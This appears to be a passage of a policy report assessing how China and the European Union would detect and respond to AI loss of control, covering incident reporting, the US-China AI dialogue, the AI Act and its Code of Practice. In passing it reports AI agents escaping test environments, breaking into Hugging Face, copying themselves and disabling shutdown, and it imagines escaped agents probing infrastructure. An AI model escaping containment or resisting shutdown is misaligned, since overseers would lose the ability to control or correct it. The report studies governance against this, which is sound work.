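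China sets shorter deadlines than Britain for reporting cyberattacks. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents within one hour, and most other organisations within four. Britain's bill would allow 24 hours. As in Britain, the duty falls on the organisation whose network is affected. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory's test environment and harmed nobody, the laboratory probably wouldn't have to report it.

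China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI security among the risks that officials should guard against. This brings AI into the system China uses for earthquakes and epidemics, but the brief mention gives officials no procedure for disconnecting a rogue model. The Communist Party's recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), adopted in October 2025, call for better AI laws and ethical rules, and for using AI throughout the economy.

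A general AI law could fill some of these gaps. The State Council put one on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024, then left it off in 2025. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, though such research can go on for years before a bill appears.

In an emergency, officials might not wait for a law written for the purpose. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. An AI company would have good reason to obey an informal call from the same regulator. Officials therefore have more power to stop a company than China's AI rules give them, but they can use it only if they know something is wrong.

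### Spreading AI while keeping it under control

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control". He asked the authorities to pay close attention to risks within the technology and risks from its use.

His government also wants AI used almost everywhere. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country that meets those targets could find it hard to manage without AI, which is the passive form of loss of control. The agent guidelines propose keeping the final decision with users, but that gives limited protection if users have come to approve whatever the agent suggests.

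Open-weight models create a sharper conflict, because Chinese developers release many of the most capable ones. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If it had done something similar outside a test, the CAC could have ordered Moonshot to stop offering the model, but the order would not have applied to copies abroad.

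Open models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that open models make the world safer from ordinary hackers, though this reasoning doesn't apply to a model that might copy itself and resist shutdown. The frameworks set no point at which a developer should keep a model's weights private.

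### Sincere preparation or diplomatic positioning

One reading of Chinese policy is that the leadership believes the danger is real and is preparing for it. The 2024 framework appeared two years before the incidents and resignations that made loss of control a major public issue in America. The CAC sharpened the scenario in 2025, when it could have dropped it. In April 2025, Xi raised the risks of AI at a Politburo study session and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. His audience there was Party leaders, not foreign governments. The World Internet Conference's frontier risk report, written mostly by Chinese authors, went further and recommended thresholds set in advance and a means of shutdown.

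The other reading is that talk of human control helps China present itself as the responsible power. China published the first framework in English as well as Chinese, and the introduction linked it to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme Xi launched in 2023. China also leads an international AI bloc, which Singapore has been considering joining. When Anthropic called for a slower pace in September 2026, the Party-owned *Global Times* dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. That same month, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned about advanced AI, citing American models that could threaten Chinese infrastructure.

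These readings are compatible, since a government can fear a risk and also use it to win diplomatic support. Chen's warning may be sincere, because a model that can break into a power grid is dangerous whoever built it. There is fairly good evidence that officials take loss of control seriously, but much less that they would give something up to prevent it. The best evidence of that would be a binding rule that blocked the release of a leading Chinese model, and no such rule exists.

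### How the talks with Washington began

Fudan University traces the official US-China dialogue on AI to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023. The two governments first met to discuss AI on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as "setting up the table", without major agreements. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years.

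Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called future talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported. He wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. By July the two sides had not agreed on a place or an agenda. Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones.

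The meeting took place in New York on 20 September, about 18 weeks after Trump left Beijing. It was part of a round of trade talks led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Export controls on chips were off the agenda, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

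China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators meet often and have their presidents' attention, which helped produce an agreement within days. But either side could suspend the AI talks over a tariff dispute.

### The September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together:

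| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the new American name for it. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Both versions probably refer to the same systems, because the American term covers ordinary AI. But an official in a hurry could misread an alert about a "Super Intelligence incident" as news that somebody had built a superintelligence.

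A more serious gap is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the American proposal in New York covered incidents that count as national security threats. An agent from an American company breaking into a Chinese hospital would surely qualify. Kimi K3's behaviour in the British test might not qualify, although it could be the more useful warning.

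The channel would be most valuable when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an escaped American AI agent began probing Chinese power stations. Chinese officials already suspect that American models threaten their infrastructure, so they might assume that Washington had ordered it. If Washington quickly told them that the agent was out of control and shared technical details to help block it, that could prevent retaliation. But the warning would work only if Chinese officials believed it, and it would reveal that an American company had lost control of a powerful model. Governments will be more willing to report such accidents if they have agreed beforehand what they must report and how the other side may use the information.

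Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments opened that hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 which nuclear accidents they had to tell each other about. A hotline also helps only if somebody answers it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

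Some Chinese participants seem to want these details settled. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to a person involved on the Chinese side. Its article, republished as Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US-China AI dialogue in November discuss?"), suggests that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report through the channel, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country fails to report.

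The article also calls for more countries to have a voice in AI governance. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has ruled out anything that drifts "toward global governance". The two sides could agree on a reporting deadline without resolving this disagreement, but they would probably struggle to extend it to other countries.

### What happened in November

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the talks to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*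 (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy.

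The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described a more specific agreement that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a single drone strike, but the second might not. Either would go beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the meeting contains no military pledge, so for now the evidence for the agreement is Bessent's description.

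It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session on AI. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next round as due that month. The governments may have treated the presidents' meeting as the promised exchange, or the round may have been delayed. The two governments have another opportunity in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

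Competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between competing for the lead and keeping people in charge of military decisions. His view is plausible for a military pledge or an alert system, since neither requires a country to slow down. It would be much harder to defend in talks about delaying superintelligence, because the treaty designs depend on both countries disclosing their chips.

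### The five tests

| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk | Pass | Both safety frameworks describe AI that escapes human control and seeks power |
| Trigger | Fail | The 2024 framework mentions a threshold without setting one; the numerical tests for chatbots concern their answers |
| Responsible body | Partial | The CAC regulates AI, but no published document gives it the job of watching for loss of control |
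| Legal power | Partial | Regulators can suspend a public AI service, but the generative AI measures exempt unreleased models |
| Prepared response | Partial | The emergency plan mentions AI, and developers are supposed to be able to stop their agents; the channel to Washington has no known procedures |

China's results are close to America's, but its weaknesses differ. American law gives the public and outside experts more information about frontier developers, while Chinese officials could probably stop a company faster once they decided to. The CAC could add a trigger without waiting for a general AI law. It already requires companies to test and register chatbots, so it could also require them to test for self-copying or resistance to shutdown, and refuse to register any model that exceeded a set limit. To catch the danger before release, it would have to end the exemption for models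 still in development.

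## European Union: binding duties for the largest models

The European Union, unlike Britain and the United States, has a law written for frontier AI that lets officials take a dangerous model off the market. This law, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce its duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

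### Which models the strictest duties cover

The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

A company can estimate beforehand whether it will cross that line, because training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

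Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations go into predicting the token, and four into working out how to adjust the model afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold, but about a third of the 10^26 FLOP threshold that California and South Korea use. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would need 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below all three thresholds. The Act counts all the computing power used in training, so reinforcement learning would add to either model's total.

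According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue in the same notice that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end.

Those duties are set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text. The company must:

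- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack

Open-weight models get no exemption from these duties. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* covers loss of control in a list of risks that includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. Article 55 does not mention loss of control, and a recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. The detail is in a separate code.

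### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. A company that follows the code can use it to show compliance with the Act. Other companies have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute copy) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. It describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

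#### Setting the limits

For each of the four risks, a company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It decides how much risk is acceptable and explains why, leaving a margin for tests that underestimate the model or safeguards that fail. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

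If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has fixed the problem. This gives some legal force to companies' own triggers, but the companies still choose them. One developer could treat a model as too dangerous if it disabled its shutdown in 1% of trials, and another could choose 10%. Both might comply if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, accepted their reasons.

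#### What a company files

The company must finish its safety framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it. It also writes a Model Report, which contains:

- its reasons for thinking the risks are acceptable
- test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports from outside evaluators
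- a description of its safeguards
- an outline of how it intends to develop the model over the next six months

The Model Report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full version up to 15 business days after release, as long as it provides a shorter one first. The company doesn't need approval to release the model, so officials may read the evidence only after the public has the model. That would be too late for an open-weight model, because downloaded copies can't be recalled.

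#### Reporting incidents

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

As in California, these deadlines start only when the company discovers that its model was involved. A near miss has no deadline of its own, but the company may have to update its Model Report after one.

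### Who signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the rest of the code "overreach", according to TechInformed.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules would hold back innovation and that European AI policy was going in the wrong direction, as Euronews (2025) reported. No Chinese developer has signed either. The Act still applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and foreign companies must appoint a representative there. But the AI Office knows less in advance about how non-signatories will manage their risks.

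### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

South Korea's maximum fine, by comparison, is about $20,000. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use these powers if those are not enough.

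The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received requests, about safety or copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

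The summer's incidents brought OpenAI and Anthropic under closer scrutiny. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office had sent both companies requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

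By early December the Commission had apparently not fined any provider or restricted any model under these rules. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case that can survive in court, but frontier AI can change a lot in that time. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles about every four months.

The AI Office also has few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit. Britain's AISI has over a hundred technical experts but no power to compel companies. The EU does have some outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, both described in the European Commission's *Commission starts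 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Officials may also hear about incidents late. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He may have been objecting to the timing, because Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act.

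### What the simplification package changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, now known as the AI Omnibus, to make it easier and cheaper to follow. Critics of the Act had wanted relief, and on some rules they got it:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the package |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
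| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | No change |

While the package was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The 10^25 threshold also remained. One change strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If an agent built this way misbehaves, the same officials can examine both the agent and its underlying model.

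### Two views of advanced AI

The AI Continent Action Plan, which the Commission published in April 2025, is the EU's strategy for growth in AI. It covers computing power, data, skills, business adoption and simpler rules. Its most ambitious idea is a set of "AI gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. At the earlier estimate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip, one gigafactory could reach the Act's threshold in about three days:

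10^25 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

The plan therefore presents this kind of model as something Europe needs to build, while the Act treats the same kind of model as a possible source of large-scale harm. A government can reasonably hold both views, as it does about aircraft or nuclear power. But the plan is not a strategy for superintelligence, and the money it directs to computing power does not depend on progress in controlling what people build with it.

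The European Commission said the simplification proposal would bring the Act into line with the plan's "innovation friendly" approach. In practice, this meant looser rules for how thousands of businesses use AI but unchanged rules for a few large developers, most of them American. If the gigafactories succeed, the Commission would be promoting European frontier models while deciding whether to restrict them, and it might find a recall much harder to order.

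### Is compute the right threshold?

Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, as DeepSeek's cheaply built R1 showed. If researchers needed only a third as much computing power each year, a model equivalent to the 400-billion-parameter example would fall below the EU's threshold within two years:

3.6 × 10^25 / 3^2 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The threshold can also cover too many models. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. A small AI Office could then spend its time on models well behind the frontier.

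The main reply is that compute decides only which models officials look at first. A company knows the figure before training ends, when the finished model can't yet be tested. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the expert panel. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, include the size of the model and its training data, the model's autonomy and its access to tools. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

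This reply works better against the objection that the threshold catches too many models than against the objection that it misses dangerous ones. Companies have a strong incentive to ask for an exemption, but nobody has the same incentive to report a small, dangerous model, and the Commission can designate one only after somebody notices it.

### Models that never reach the market

The Act might not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in training. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

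There are good arguments that it often does. Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development, and under the code, companies are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life. The Commission also treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to others. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exception for internal use does not apply to models with systemic risk.

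But the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act most clearly covers a model that its developer plans to sell in Europe. A company that trained a model purely to speed up its own research in California, and never offered it to Europeans, would have a much stronger case that the Act doesn't apply. Amodei and others worry about this use because AI that improves AI could become dangerous even if it is never sold.

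### Costs for European companies

Complying with the rules has fixed costs, which are a heavier burden for smaller companies. A hypothetical €10 million a year for testing and paperwork would be 0.05% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, but 2% for one with €500 million. Mistral AI competes with American companies many times its size, so equal duties can still put it at a disadvantage.

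The Act reduces this problem in several ways. Small companies can file less detailed reports. A company that adapts someone else's model usually avoids a developer's duties unless it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the model in the sample calculation. Most European companies use AI or adapt existing models, so the systemic-risk rules will not apply to them. These companies may even benefit from the Act, because it requires developers to tell them what a model can and cannot do.

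The duties impose a real cost on the few European companies at the frontier, and the gigafactories are meant to create more such companies. Subsidising their testing would be a safer way to help them than exempting them from the duties.

### The five tests

If a model disabled its own shutdown in 5% of official trials, the AI Office would have far more options than British ministers. It could demand the developer's evidence, test the model and order better safeguards. If the developer refused, the Office could keep the model off the EU market. But no EU rule specifies whether 5% is too high, and the developer could continue training the model and selling it outside the EU.

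| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk | Pass | Recital 110 mentions problems of control; the code defines loss of control |
| Trigger | Partial | 10^25 FLOP sets off binding duties, but each company chooses the capability level at which it must stop |
| Responsible body | Pass | The AI Office alone enforces the duties for general-purpose models |
| Legal power | Pass | The AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model and impose large fines, though its reach over purely internal models is disputed |
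| Prepared response | Partial | Companies must prepare safeguards and report incidents, but the EU has published no plan for a model that nobody can shut down |

These are the best results of any government examined here, mainly because the law names who can act and what they can do. The response is less developed. In March 2026 the Commission published draft enforcement procedures. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes them as giving companies tightly structured rights of defence. Those rights make sense in a dispute over a fine but would be less suitable if an AI agent were spreading between hospitals and officials had hours to act.

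The EU could fix the trigger more easily, by revising the code to set one loss-of-control tier for every signatory in place of the limits that each company writes for itself. The code's drafters suggested a review about every two years, so the first would be due in mid-2027.
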